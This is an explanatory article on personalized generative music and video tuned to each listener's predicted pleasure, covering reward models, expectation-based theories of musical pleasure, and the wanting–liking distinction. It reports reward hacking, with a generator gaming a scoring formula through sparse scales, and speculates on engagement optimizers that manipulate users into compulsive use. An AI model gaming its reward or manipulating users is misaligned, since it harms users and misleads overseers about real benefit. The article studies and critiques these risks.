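# Risks of generative media optimized for each listener's predicted pleasure

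## What it means to optimize media for a listener's pleasure

Personalized generative media are music, video or conversation that an AI system creates for one person, guided by a prediction of how that person will respond. They combine two older technologies: generators, which produce a song or video from a short instruction, and recommenders, which predict what each user of a streaming service will play next. A company can use the predictions to steer the generator toward whatever one listener is predicted to enjoy most. Critics fear that people would find such media hard to stop using, or that the media would influence them in ways they would reject if they understood the influence. Music is the clearest case for examining these fears because psychologists have a measurable theory of musical pleasure, based on what a listener expects to hear next.

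Suppose a music service composes each track for a single subscriber. She skips a saxophone piece after twenty seconds, plays a slow piano piece twice, and gives five stars to a song that changes key near its end. The service then composes a slow piano song with a late key change. If she plays it through, the following track goes further in the same direction, and if she skips it, the service tries something else. The process is a closed loop because her response to each track changes the next one.

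### The loop, step by step

The service begins by recording a pleasure signal, meaning any measurement that stands in for liking, such as a rating, a skip, a reported chill or a brain recording. *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training* (2025) describes a music generator that merges one user's star ratings and listening time into a single score. Such signals are noisy, so a service that reacts to every rating is partly fitting random variation. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), 62 people rated the same recordings of 22 female singers in two sessions. A person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.49 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the lowest correlation was slightly below zero.

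Next the service fits a model of the listener. One form is a reward model, which predicts a person's or a population's response and supplies the score that developers then train a generator to raise. *TuneJury* (2026) uses the term for a model that learns from people's comparisons between pieces of music. The usual formula, which Herremans and Roy (2025) set out in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, gives each clip a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

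P(listener prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

A written description of a listener's taste can also guide a music generator. *PAG-Agent* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the audio of a person's favorite songs, along with facts such as age, occupation and cultural background. The model writes a profile listing the person's stylistic preferences and the styles to avoid, and a second model turns the profile into instructions for the generator.

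The service then generates candidates, and it has two ways to use the predicted scores. It can compose many tracks and play the one that scores highest. Or it can retrain the generator so that high-scoring tracks become more probable. Herremans and Roy write the aim of that training as the expected score minus a penalty:

maximize E[r(track)] − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the retrained generator's output has drifted from the original's. A larger β keeps the two closer together and reduces the score's influence on the output. Finally, the service plays the track, observes the listener's response and updates its model.

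Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, built a loop of this kind and ran it for twenty rounds at a time. In each round, a language model proposes three ways to please the rater, composes a piece for each, and receives a ranking of the three new pieces and the best one so far. Every five rounds, the model rewrites its description of what the rater values. The raters were 16 scoring formulas, and tests with people are still to come. One formula rewarded pieces that kept every note within a certain octave, and another rewarded a tempo of 150 beats per minute.

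The loop closed 25% of the gap between the starting piece's score and a perfect score after one round, and 52% after twenty. When the same model composed sixty varied pieces without feedback, the best of them closed 62% on average. Feedback gave a clear advantage for only two of the sixteen formulas, both with targets that the model rarely reached by sampling alone. Hidaka and colleagues also asked the model which of two unfamiliar pieces a rater would prefer, and its accuracy stayed near chance. A loop can evidently raise its score without the model gaining a usable understanding of what the rater values.

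### Generating and recommending

A recommender chooses from a catalogue, which assumes that something suitable already exists for every user at every moment, as Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*. Their system makes new pictures instead. They trained it on about 193,000 ratings that 210 people had given to photographs. An operator enters a user's identity and a desired rating of "like", and the system produces images to match. One setting controls how closely the output follows the user's taste, and raising it yields images that fit better but vary less. The original raters were not available to judge the new pictures, so the evidence that the system works comes from a second model's predictions of what each user would like.

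*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same move from a fixed pool to generation on demand at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

A recommender can only offer songs that people wrote for other reasons. A generator can produce a track halfway between two of a listener's favorites, or one that exaggerates a favorite feature beyond any existing recording, and it can adjust after each hearing. But in the experiment with simulated raters, the loop made less progress when the target was further from what the language model tended to compose anyway. When a target was one standard deviation more unusual than average, the loop closed about 11 percentage points less of the gap.

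### One listener or the average listener

Most work on training music generators from preferences has aimed to please the average listener. MusicRL, which Herremans and Roy call the first music generator fine-tuned from human feedback at scale, learned from about 300,000 pairwise choices by many users. Herremans and Roy wrote in 2025 that personalization "remains largely unexplored".

Choosing the track with the highest average rating and choosing each listener's favorite can lead to different music. Suppose half of an audience gives track A five stars and track B one star, the other half does the reverse, and everyone gives track C four. Track C has the highest average, so a system that goes by the average plays it to everybody, while a system that maximizes each person's rating plays A to the first half and B to the second.

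Listeners differ a good deal in which voices they like. For pop singing, Bruder and colleagues attributed 74% of the stable variation in ratings to private taste and only 26% to taste that listeners shared. For lullabies and opera, the private share was 61%. The singers were unaccompanied and performed the same few melodies, so the figures could be different for whole songs in different genres. A model can learn some of the differences between listeners. In *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* (Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés, 2025), computational models of how people respond to predictable and unpredictable melodies predicted individuals' favorite genres and their pleasure in real compositions.

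Mao and colleagues tested whether tailoring music to the individual adds anything. Fifty people rated generated albums without knowing that any had been tailored. Albums from a generic prompt scored 3.68 out of 5 for personal preference, albums from a single instruction that included the person's songs and details scored 4.12, and albums made using the written profile scored 4.76. Ratings of musicality, meaning quality apart from one's own taste, barely changed (4.30, 4.42 and 4.40). *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) analyzed votes from many users and found that predicted musicality influenced general preference far more than how closely a clip followed its instructions. A system that learns from pooled votes therefore learns mostly what sounds well made, and tailoring to the individual can add to that. In the album test, tailoring with the profile raised personal preference by just over a point compared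 with the generic prompt, though the test used only one batch of music and had no feedback loop. The 4.76 score is also so close to the maximum that the scale could not show much further improvement.

### Liking, wanting and habit

What a closed loop maximizes depends on what its signal measures. A person's hedonic response is the pleasure or displeasure they feel while taking in a piece of media. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives when it happens. Wanting is the motivational pull to seek or continue the experience, and it can rise or fall separately from liking. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, defend the view that the brain's dopamine systems drive wanting for drugs and other rewards but not the pleasure of consuming them. According to this theory, drugs leave those systems oversensitive for a long time in some vulnerable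 people, so wanting grows while liking does not. Habit is distinct from both liking and wanting. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* describes it as a link between a cue and a behavior that people learn by repetition and that can persist after the behavior stops being rewarding.

Streaming companies mostly see engagement, meaning observed use such as minutes played, clicks and return visits. Suppose three subscribers each listen for three hours. Ana plays one long piece after another and enjoys nearly all of it. Ben keeps pressing "next" because the following track might be the great one, and would rate most of what he hears as mediocre. Carla starts the music whenever she sits down at her desk and would hardly notice if it got worse. The company logs 180 minutes for each of them, although Ana's session reflects liking, Ben's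 reflects wanting and Carla's reflects habit.

Even close observation may not settle which is which. In a cinema experiment, people who often ate popcorn at films kept eating it when it was stale, while people who rarely ate it stopped. This looks like habit without liking. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests instead that a film may feel incomplete to the regulars without popcorn, which gives them a reason to eat it even when it tastes bad. Carla might likewise feel that something is missing when her desk is silent, and so have a reason to keep listening even when she doesn't enjoy what she hears.

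Recording several signals separately helps distinguish liking from other reasons for listening. The recommender in *Affective Music Recommendation* (2026) logs the share of each song that a user plays, an optional rating, and the user's self-reported mood before a session and, optionally, after it. Long sessions with low ratings and unchanged mood would suggest that the person keeps listening for some reason other than liking the music.

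Compulsion is continued use that the person does not endorse or finds hard to stop, especially when liking no longer explains it. Ben's listening would be compulsive if he had meant to sleep at eleven, resented still listening at two, and did the same the next night. Listening that he was glad of would not count, however long it lasted. The term is disputed even for drug use, and Robinson and Berridge discuss the objection that addiction is never truly compulsive.

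Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, though accounts differ on the exact test. If a service found that Ben couldn't leave during an unresolved harmony, and ended every track on one to keep him from closing the app, that would plausibly be manipulation. Manipulation can also happen without compulsion. For example, a single well-timed song could push someone into a purchase they would otherwise have refused. People can also compulsively overuse something that nobody designed to hold them.

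### When the score and the pleasure part

Any pleasure signal is a proxy, and a proxy that works well across ordinary music can fail when a system searches hard for the highest score. Each predicted score combines the listener's true liking with an error, so the top track among a thousand candidates wins partly because the listener would like it and partly because the model overrates it. If liking and error vary equally and independently, along bell curves, half of the winner's lead over the average track is error. A harder search then still finds music the listener likes more, but the gain is smaller than predicted. The problem is worse when the generator can produce music unlike anything the model learned from, because errors there can be very large and the search selects for them. The score then keeps rising while liking stalls or falls. Engineers call this reward hacking or specification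 gaming, and Hidaka and colleagues observed it in music. One of their formulas rewarded rising melodies, and some runs produced sparse, repetitive scales. In one run the model cut a piece from five voices to two and reached a perfect score within six rounds, without ever identifying rising melody as what the formula rewarded. A human listener would probably have rejected such pieces, but whether a long search would find weaknesses in people's own responses remains an open question.

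An early forecast of that search, called "hyperslop", predicted that platforms would combine generators with automated A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions to different groups and keeps the one that performs better. An optimizer would alter a property of the output, such as color saturation, cuteness, or a setting with no human meaning, keep any change that raised engagement, and test again. Each demographic group could have its own optimizer and, once content became cheap enough, so could each person. The forecast cited video thumbnails as a precedent, because years of testing had already filled them with staring, open-mouthed faces. It also included a guess that many people would open such an app mainly to laugh at it, and that only a few would stay too long. The optimizers in this forecast target engagement, so the resulting media could hold Ben for hours without giving him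 any more pleasure. A system that maximized liking itself would carry a different risk, and the two risks need separate evidence.

### The evidence so far

No published study has tested the whole loop on people over months. Herremans and Roy noted that the field also lacked methods for adapting to changing tastes, and any listener's tastes would change over that time. The available evidence covers parts of the system. Listening experiments measure how expectation produces pleasure, and therefore whether a generator has a real target to optimize, but they record responses to a short piece rather than a year of use. Drug and imaging studies can distinguish wanting from liking, but they use music that was not composed for the individual participant. Laboratory prototypes close the loop, but only briefly and for few people.

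Commercial deployments reach more people than laboratory studies do, but they usually measure revenue and engagement, which cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. Randomized trials provide the most direct evidence on compulsion because they can show that a product caused use that people regret or struggle to stop. The argument that generated media would be "digital heroin" depends on such findings, but the trials so far have tested other products. Formal models and simulations work out the conditions under which a system that maximizes predicted response would start to manipulate its users, but only observation can establish whether those conditions hold for actual listeners.

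## Listening experiments on expectation and musical pleasure

According to the expectation theory of musical pleasure, listeners predict what will come next, and part of their enjoyment depends on how those predictions turn out. Psychologists can express the predictions as probabilities, which lets them measure how surprising each note or chord is and test whether listeners prefer the more surprising ones.

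### From expectation to learning

In *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956), the music theorist Leonard Meyer explained musical emotion mainly in terms of expectation. According to *Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?*, he expanded an earlier idea that music pleases listeners by satisfying some of their expectations and violating others.

In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking follows an inverted U, rising with a work's complexity to a peak at an intermediate level and then falling. He was building on Wilhelm Wundt's 19th-century argument that people take most pleasure in moderate stimulation.

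Decades of tests gave mixed results, partly because researchers measured complexity in different and sometimes arbitrary ways. *Relationships between surprise, liking, and error perception in musical listening* (Korkor, Noreika and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the 57 studies covered in a 2017 review by Chmiel and Schubert, 15 strongly supported the full inverted U, while 35 found that liking only rose or only fell. Those 35 results are compatible with an inverted U if the experimenters happened to sample one side of it, but that also makes the theory hard to refute.

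In *Sweet Anticipation* (2006), David Huron distinguished several sources of expectation. Schematic expectations come from the style of the music, veridical expectations from knowing the particular piece, and dynamic expectations from patterns in the past few moments. Someone who knows a song by heart may therefore know that a strange chord is coming and still find it strange. Korkor and colleagues note that schematic expectations have generally overridden veridical ones in experiments, which may help explain how a familiar song keeps its effect.

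*Predictive processes and the peculiar case of music* (Koelsch, Vuust and Friston, 2018) applies predictive coding, a general theory of the brain, to listening. According to the theory, higher brain regions send predictions to sensory regions such as the auditory cortex. Any mismatch between the prediction and the sound travels back up as a prediction error, which corrects later predictions. The brain gives an error more weight when the prediction was confident, so a wrong note in a nursery rhyme gets more weight than an odd note in a passage where almost anything could follow.

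The theory alone does not explain pleasure, but many researchers think that learning is itself rewarding. Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, point out that people will give up money for information they cannot use, such as early news of a reward they cannot change. Listeners have nothing to learn from a tune they can predict completely or from random notes with no pattern. If learning is pleasurable, liking should therefore peak somewhere between the two, as Berlyne proposed.

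### Measuring surprise and uncertainty

Surprise, also called information content, measures how improbable an event was for the listener. Uncertainty, or entropy, measures how unsure the listener was beforehand. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, give these formulas for a chord:

surprise = −log₂ p(chord | preceding chords)

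uncertainty = −Σ p(x | preceding chords) · log₂ p(x | preceding chords)

The sum runs over every chord x that could come next. Surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of a chord's probability adds one bit. Uncertainty is the average surprise the listener can expect, with each possible chord weighted by its probability.

Suppose three chords could follow a passage, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The listener's uncertainty is 0.57 bits. The most likely chord carries only 0.15 bits of surprise, while each of the other two carries 4.32 bits. If a less predictable passage could lead to four chords, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, uncertainty rises to 1.92 bits, and even the most likely chord carries 1.32 bits of surprise.

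These numbers change as the listener learns. If one of the rare chords keeps appearing in the same place, the listener may come to assign it a probability of 0.6. Its surprise then falls from 4.32 bits to 0.74, although the sound is identical. To surprise the listener by four bits again, a composer has to write something else.

Researchers cannot observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them with a computer model. Most of the experiments use Information Dynamics of Music (IDyOM), which counts how often each note or chord followed sequences of different lengths in a collection of training music, then combines the counts into probabilities. One part of the model learns from the whole collection to represent a lifetime of listening, while another learns only from the piece that is playing.

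IDyOM combines the two estimates with a geometric mean. If a chord has a probability of 0.05 in the training music but 0.45 in the song so far, an equal weighting gives √(0.05 × 0.45) = 0.15. The model then rescales the values for all the options so that they add up to 1. Gold and colleagues gave more weight to whichever estimate was less uncertain.

The training music determines whose expectations the model represents. Gold and colleagues trained theirs on 903 melodies: 152 Canadian folk songs, 566 German folk songs and 185 chorale melodies that Bach had harmonized. They turned away volunteers who named jazz or atonal music among their favorites, because such music often departs from the patterns in these melodies. A generator personalized to one listener would need a model of what that listener has heard.

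IDyOM has accounted for up to 83% of the variation in which pitch listeners expect next. But when Gold and colleagues asked 24 people to rate how unexpected whole excerpts sounded, the best version of the model accounted for only 13% of the variation in their ratings.

Some expectations also depend on the sound itself. Cheung and colleagues asked 25 people how surprising they found chords from pop songs, and of the four models compared, IDyOM predicted the ratings best. Adding a model of how closely each chord resembled the sounds still in short-term memory improved the predictions, though learned patterns explained more than twice as much of the variation. A generator that tracked only the names of the chords would not account for this similarity in sound.

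### How much surprise listeners like

Gold and colleagues tested the inverted U in 2019. In their first study, 43 people rated how much they liked 55 excerpts of real melodies, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each excerpt lasted about 30 seconds and was played one note at a time on a synthesized flute. The researchers dropped every rating of a melody that the listener recognized. Liking followed an inverted U for surprise and a weaker one for uncertainty. Both curves appeared again in a second study with 27 new listeners and 12 of the excerpts.

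The curves were statistically reliable but shallow. For surprise, a straight-line model explained 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and a curved one explained 26.3%. The fitted curve peaks about 1.2 standard deviations below the excerpts' average surprise, so listeners tended to prefer predictable melodies. An excerpt at the peak would score about 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than one of average surprise, while an excerpt two standard deviations more surprising than average would score about 0.8 points lower. Avoiding very surprising melodies would therefore improve the average listener's ratings more than finding the ideal amount of surprise.

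Some of the same researchers later played 50 of these excerpts to 24 people in a brain scanner and had them rate their liking with a joystick on a scale from −150 to 150 (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2023, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*). This time, the inverted U for surprise disappeared. Liking fell by 12.3 points for each standard deviation of extra surprise, and adding a curve did not significantly improve the fit. Liking still followed an inverted U for uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the scanner's noise pushed people toward predictable music. They also say that few of their real melodies were simple enough to show the rising side of the curve.

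The 2023 paper's best model combined surprise and uncertainty and explained 49.6% of the variation in liking. Part of that percentage reflects differences between participants, because the model includes terms for how generously each person rates and how strongly surprise affects their liking. A comparable model with surprise alone explained 46.2%, and adding uncertainty, the curvature terms and the interaction raised this by only 3.4 percentage points.

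Not all experiments have produced an inverted U. Korkor and colleagues expected one but found that people strongly preferred the most predictable melodies. In the first of their three experiments, 182 people heard short, conventional tunes and then versions with one note changed. The researchers used IDyOM to choose replacement notes that ranged from likely to very unlikely. Listeners often heard the very unlikely notes as mistakes, although they were more forgiving in jazz than in classical melodies. A short tune leaves little room for a single odd note to become part of a larger pattern, so listeners might tolerate more surprise in a longer piece.

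Two further studies did find that people preferred a middle level of predictability or complexity. In *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music*, people learned an artificial musical grammar and then judged how pleasant different final notes were. They liked notes of intermediate probability best. In *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026) let people and budgerigars choose between places where different tone sequences played. Both species' choices were consistent with an inverted U-shaped curve.

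*Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* found that liking followed an inverted U against people's own ratings of predictability, but not against IDyOM's figures. People liked existing melodies and ones made for the experiment equally when they heard each set alone, but liked the existing melodies more when the sets were mixed. In a closed loop, each new track would change the context in which the listener judges the next one.

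### When a surprise pleases

An average level of surprise doesn't show whether an unexpected chord came when the listener had a clear idea of what would follow or when the listener was unsure. In *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019) tested how this difference affects pleasure. They trained a model on about 80,000 chords from 745 songs in the US Billboard charts. Then 39 people listened to 30 chord progressions from the songs and used a slider to rate how pleasant each chord was. The researchers had removed the melodies, lyrics and original rhythms, moved every progression into the same key and made each chord last 2.4 seconds.

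People gave high ratings to surprising chords when they had been confident about what would follow, and to unsurprising chords when they had been unsure. In the worked example, they would favor the 4.32-bit chord in the clear passage and the 1.32-bit chord in the vague one. Gold and colleagues describe these preferences the wrong way round in the introduction to their 2023 paper, but correctly in its abstract.

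In *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés asked two large groups to choose between melodies and found a different pattern. Overall, liking followed an inverted U, but people preferred small surprises in melodies with low uncertainty and larger ones in melodies with high uncertainty.

| Study | Listeners | Music | Preferred surprise when uncertainty was low | Preferred surprise when uncertainty was high |
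|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues (2019) | 39 | 30 chord progressions | High | Low |
| Gold and colleagues (2019), first study | 43 | 55 melodies | Low or medium | Low |
| Gold and colleagues (2023) | 24 | 50 melodies | Medium | Low |
| Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025) | Two large groups | Melodies | Smaller | Larger |

The 2019 chord study suggests that a generator should make a large departure when a melody has become easy to predict, while the 2025 study suggests a small one. A generator that followed the wrong rule would make its music worse each time it applied the rule.

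Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Cheung and colleagues collected a rating for each chord, while Gold and colleagues averaged surprise over whole melodies. In Gold and colleagues' melodies, surprise and uncertainty were also correlated (0.44 in 2019 and 0.48 in 2023), which makes their effects hard to separate. Their interaction in the 2019 melody study narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

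The music also differed in average uncertainty, which ranged from 2.34 to 3.86 bits in the chord progressions and from 3.97 to 5.36 bits in Gold and colleagues' 2023 melodies. The least uncertain melody therefore scored higher than the most uncertain progression, but the two scales do not match exactly because chords and notes have different sets of possible continuations.

For melodies, the evidence from Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés's university in Barcelona probably deserves more weight because it comes from larger groups. *From Prediction to Pleasure* (Divarco, 2026) reports a newer experiment from the same university, which varied surprise and uncertainty independently. The amount of surprise its 100 participants preferred again depended on uncertainty. For single chords, the 2019 result remains the most direct evidence.

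Researchers have presented both patterns as support for predictive coding. Cheung and colleagues describe their own chord results and the 2019 melody results as consistent with it, and Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés say the same of their own results. Because the theory accommodates opposite preferences, a composer cannot yet use it to choose which surprise to write. For that, researchers would have to specify, before the experiment, how much a listener can learn from each event.

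### The dispute over the nucleus accumbens

The nucleus accumbens is a small structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards such as food and money. It is part of the ventral striatum, where activity rises the more listeners like the music, according to a review of 38 imaging studies that Gold and colleagues cite. Researchers disagree about whether well-judged surprises in the music cause that activity.

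In Cheung and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the combination of surprise and uncertainty that predicted pleasure also predicted activity in the amygdala, hippocampus and auditory cortex. Activity in the nucleus accumbens varied with uncertainty alone. Stefan Koelsch, the senior author, said in *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2019) that this region "might not be driving the experience of pleasure per se".

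Shany, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, reached a more favorable conclusion about the nucleus accumbens. They scanned volunteers listening to piano pieces by Glass, Mussorgsky and Ligeti, with usable scans from 28 to 31 people per piece. Twenty trained musicians had separately marked the surprising moments. The nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to those moments in people who found the music more pleasant. This comparison between people doesn't show whether the stronger response causes the pleasure, since someone already enjoying a piece may react more to its surprises.

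In 2023, Gold and colleagues looked for a brain signal that rises after a surprise the listener likes and falls after one the listener dislikes. They found no significant effect in the part of the ventral striatum they had chosen in advance (p = 0.41). The expected pattern appeared only in an overlapping area they had selected with a lenient statistical threshold. They warn that some of their imaging results may be false positives.

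In Divarco's experiment, which had the larger sample, both the inverted U and its dependence on uncertainty appeared in the right anterior superior temporal gyrus, an area that processes sound. The evidence for a response to pleasing levels of surprise is therefore stronger in auditory areas than in the nucleus accumbens. A brain-guided playlist that treated activity in the nucleus accumbens as liking might sometimes be tracking the listener's uncertainty instead. Drug studies are a better test of what the reward system contributes because they change dopamine or opioid signaling directly.

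### Differences between listeners

The average curve describes many individuals poorly. In Gold and colleagues' first 2019 study, the curve bent downward for 31 of the 43 listeners. When the researchers fitted each person separately, surprise explained an average of 12% of the variation in ratings, but 42% for one listener and 0.5% for another. A generator that adjusted surprise could increase pleasure a fair amount for some people and hardly at all for others.

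Musical experience accounts for part of the difference, but the studies conflict on the direction of its effect. Gold and colleagues found that more musically sophisticated people had sharper preferences and leaned toward more predictable melodies. *Music and awe* cites an experiment with single chords in which non-musicians preferred low complexity and musicians preferred higher complexity. Results on creativity also conflict. In the artificial-grammar experiment, more creative people preferred notes of intermediate probability and less creative people preferred more probable ones, while Korkor and colleagues found no link between creativity and liking.

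People also differ in how surprising they find the same event. In Cheung and colleagues' 2023 study, an increase of one standard deviation in a chord's computed surprise raised surprise ratings by 0.53 standard deviations among musicians and 0.32 among non-musicians. One subscriber could therefore skip a song because it is too obvious and another because it is too strange, and the two skips would look identical.

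The theory barely applies to the few people with specific musical anhedonia. UBneuro's *Understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone* describes them as getting little or no pleasure from music, although they hear normally and enjoy other things. Even with accurate predictions, an optimizer could do very little to increase their pleasure from music.

### Repetition and learning

Listeners can tire of a piece without changing how much surprise they prefer. In their second 2019 study, Gold and colleagues played the same 12 excerpts seven times in one sitting. Liking fell from the first hearing to the seventh at every level of surprise, which the researchers attributed to boredom. The inverted U kept its shape, and the preferred level of surprise did not shift significantly.

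That result complicates the worked example, in which a repeated chord loses its surprise. Listeners' preferences did not shift toward excerpts that had started out more surprising, as they should have if the decline came simply from lost surprise. This may be because memory of a particular piece and expectations from its style work separately, as Huron's distinction suggests. Seven hearings in about an hour may also be too few to change expectations that took years to form.

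Gold and colleagues note that pleasure tends to grow with familiarity when other pieces come between repeats of a piece, or when hours or days separate them. Listeners then have time to absorb what they heard and forget some of the details. A streaming service already controls this spacing, and a generator could also bring back a favorite melody with a new harmony.

People can also learn to like new musical patterns. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* reports nine studies with 1,185 adults, who heard melodies in a scale that no established musical culture uses. They came to like the melodies they heard more often, and they liked those that followed the scale's usual patterns more than those that broke them. Learning followed a similar course in American and Chinese participants but varied with how rewarding people generally find music. A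 generator could therefore shape its user's taste as well as follow it, because whatever it plays often may become easier to like. These studies covered short periods, so they don't show how far taste would move over months of personalized music.

Studies of rhythm also suggest that familiarity affects the curve. In *Body maps of the sensation of musical groove*, pleasure and the desire to move both followed an inverted U as the beat became harder to predict, though the curve differed by genre. *4/4 and more, rhythmic complexity more strongly predicts groove in common meters* found a stronger relationship between complexity and groove in familiar meters. Listeners may need a firm sense of the beat to enjoy departures from it.

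### What expectation leaves out

To isolate expectation, researchers removed much of what people love in songs. Cheung and colleagues played every chord progression on the same mixture of marimba and guitars, and Gold and colleagues reduced their pieces to a single melodic line at one of three tempos. Their results therefore apply to melody and harmony without vocals, lyrics or production.

These experiments leave out personal memories. A person may love a song because it played at her wedding, and counting chord sequences won't reveal that. Researchers exclude familiar music because such associations would obscure the effect they want to measure. A newly generated song has no such associations for the listener, but a generator could imitate a song that has them.

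Social meaning also affects how much people like music. *Structure of Musical Dislikes* compared people's reasons for disliking music across genres. People disliked music more strongly when it clashed with their social identity or felt unpleasant, but complaints about its complexity had no significant relationship to the strength of dislike. Korkor and colleagues cite an experiment in which liking depended on whether the researchers said a person or a computer had made the music.

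*Effect of Timbre on the Goodness-of-Fit of Chords* (2025) describes growing evidence that duration and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a piano playing the same note, change how listeners perceive chords. The value of a surprising chord could therefore depend on which instrument plays it.

### What an optimizer could gain

Vincent Cheung, who led the 2019 chord study, suggested that its results could help "composers or even computers in writing music". A generator could use them to screen out passages that are too predictable or too chaotic, and to prepare a surprise by first making the listener confident about what comes next. It could also learn from ratings how predictable each user likes music to be.

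Optimizing surprise alone would probably increase pleasure only modestly. On Gold and colleagues' average curve, the best melody is only 0.12 points above an average one on a seven-point scale, although someone whose preferred level of surprise is far from the average could gain more. Mao and colleagues' tailored albums gained just over a point on a five-point scale. The scales and the music differ, but the gap suggests that most of the benefit of personalization comes from features such as genre, instruments and voice.

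An inverted U might seem to offer some protection against extreme pleasure, since a system cannot keep improving a song by adding surprise. A simple formula shows why the protection is limited:

liking = h − c · (s − s*)²

Here s is the surprise in the music, s* is the level the listener prefers, c measures how quickly liking drops away from that level, and h is liking at that level. The experiments estimate s* and c, but they don't establish an upper limit on h, which depends on everything else in the music and the situation. A generator could keep surprise at s* and raise h with a more appealing voice, more personal lyrics or better timing.

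Learning and boredom limit an ordinary recording more than they would limit a generator. In the repetition study, h fell while s* stayed about the same. A generator can respond to that decline by replacing the song before the listener tires of it. If s* moves over a longer period, the system could track it with frequent feedback. The generator might still lose its appeal if people tire of music in general, or if they learn its patterns so well that they have little left to learn from new songs.

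The experiments cannot show how high h could go. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that their short flute melodies may not have aroused strong feelings. Finding its upper limit would require music that moves people deeply, adjusted repeatedly to the same person over enough time for boredom and learning to take effect.

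## Drug, imaging and survey studies that separate wanting from liking

The listening experiments measured how much people enjoyed music, but compulsion depends on how strongly they want to hear more. Researchers can increase wanting in animals without changing liking, but nobody has yet shown this with music. In the main drug study of dopamine and music, wanting and liking rose and fell together. The surveys that found a difference between the two asked about other activities.

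### How wanting and liking came apart in animals

Experimenters measure a rat's wanting by how hard it will work for a reward, such as how often it presses a lever. They measure liking by its facial reactions, because a rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue rhythmically. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, describe both measures and point out that facial reactions are a poor measure of liking in humans, who can easily fake them.

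The two measures respond to different brain chemicals. Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues (2023) write in *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure* that stimulating opioid receptors in certain small clusters of neurons can at least double the pleasure that sugar gives. Reducing dopamine leaves that pleasure intact. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025) cite animal experiments in which the facial signs of liking did not weaken when researchers blocked dopamine in the striatum or destroyed the neurons that supply it.

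Kent Berridge, who did much of this work with Terry Robinson, puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the automatic pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts it. He leaves them off when he means a considered desire. The two usually occur together, but someone recovering from a drinking problem can sincerely not want a drink at a party and still need a lot of willpower to refuse one.

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that these automatic reactions can also occur without conscious feeling. In one experiment he describes, researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for thirsty volunteers to notice them. The volunteers' mood ratings did not change, but after happy faces they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than after neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. If Berridge is right,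 a listener's rating can miss part of the reaction to a song, and so can a generator that learns from ratings.

In Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, much of the extra wanting comes from cues. A drug user learns that a particular bar, for example, predicts the drug, and the bar triggers stronger wanting once the dopamine systems have become oversensitive. Meanwhile, the drug itself may feel weaker as tolerance develops. The wanting can last long after withdrawal ends and can affect people who know that the drug is no longer worth taking.

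### The kappa model

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, expressed the theory as a formula. Its simplest form is:

pull of a cue = κ · V

V is the value the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and κ (kappa) represents the current state of its body and brain. When that state is the same as it was during learning, κ equals 1 and the cue's pull equals V. Hunger, intoxication or sensitization raises κ above 1, while a full stomach lowers it below 1.

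Suppose the icon of a music app has a learned value of 10 for Ben, the subscriber who keeps pressing "next", and he rates the music 6 out of 10. With κ at 1, the icon's pull is 10. If κ doubles to 2, the pull doubles to 20, but Ben still rates the music 6 because κ does not affect how much he enjoys it. If going to bed has a pull of 15, Ben goes to bed when κ is 1 and opens the app when κ is 2. A company that measured only how often he opened the app would conclude that its music had improved.

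The learned value also stays at 10, so Ben does not expect to enjoy the music more than before. Zhang and colleagues use the term "irrational wants" for cases like this, where the pull of a reward far exceeds the benefit the person predicts from it.

An earlier model equated wanting with learned value, which changes only through prediction errors, which also feature in theories of musical pleasure. Under that model, a cue cannot become more attractive until the animal tries the reward again and finds it better than expected.

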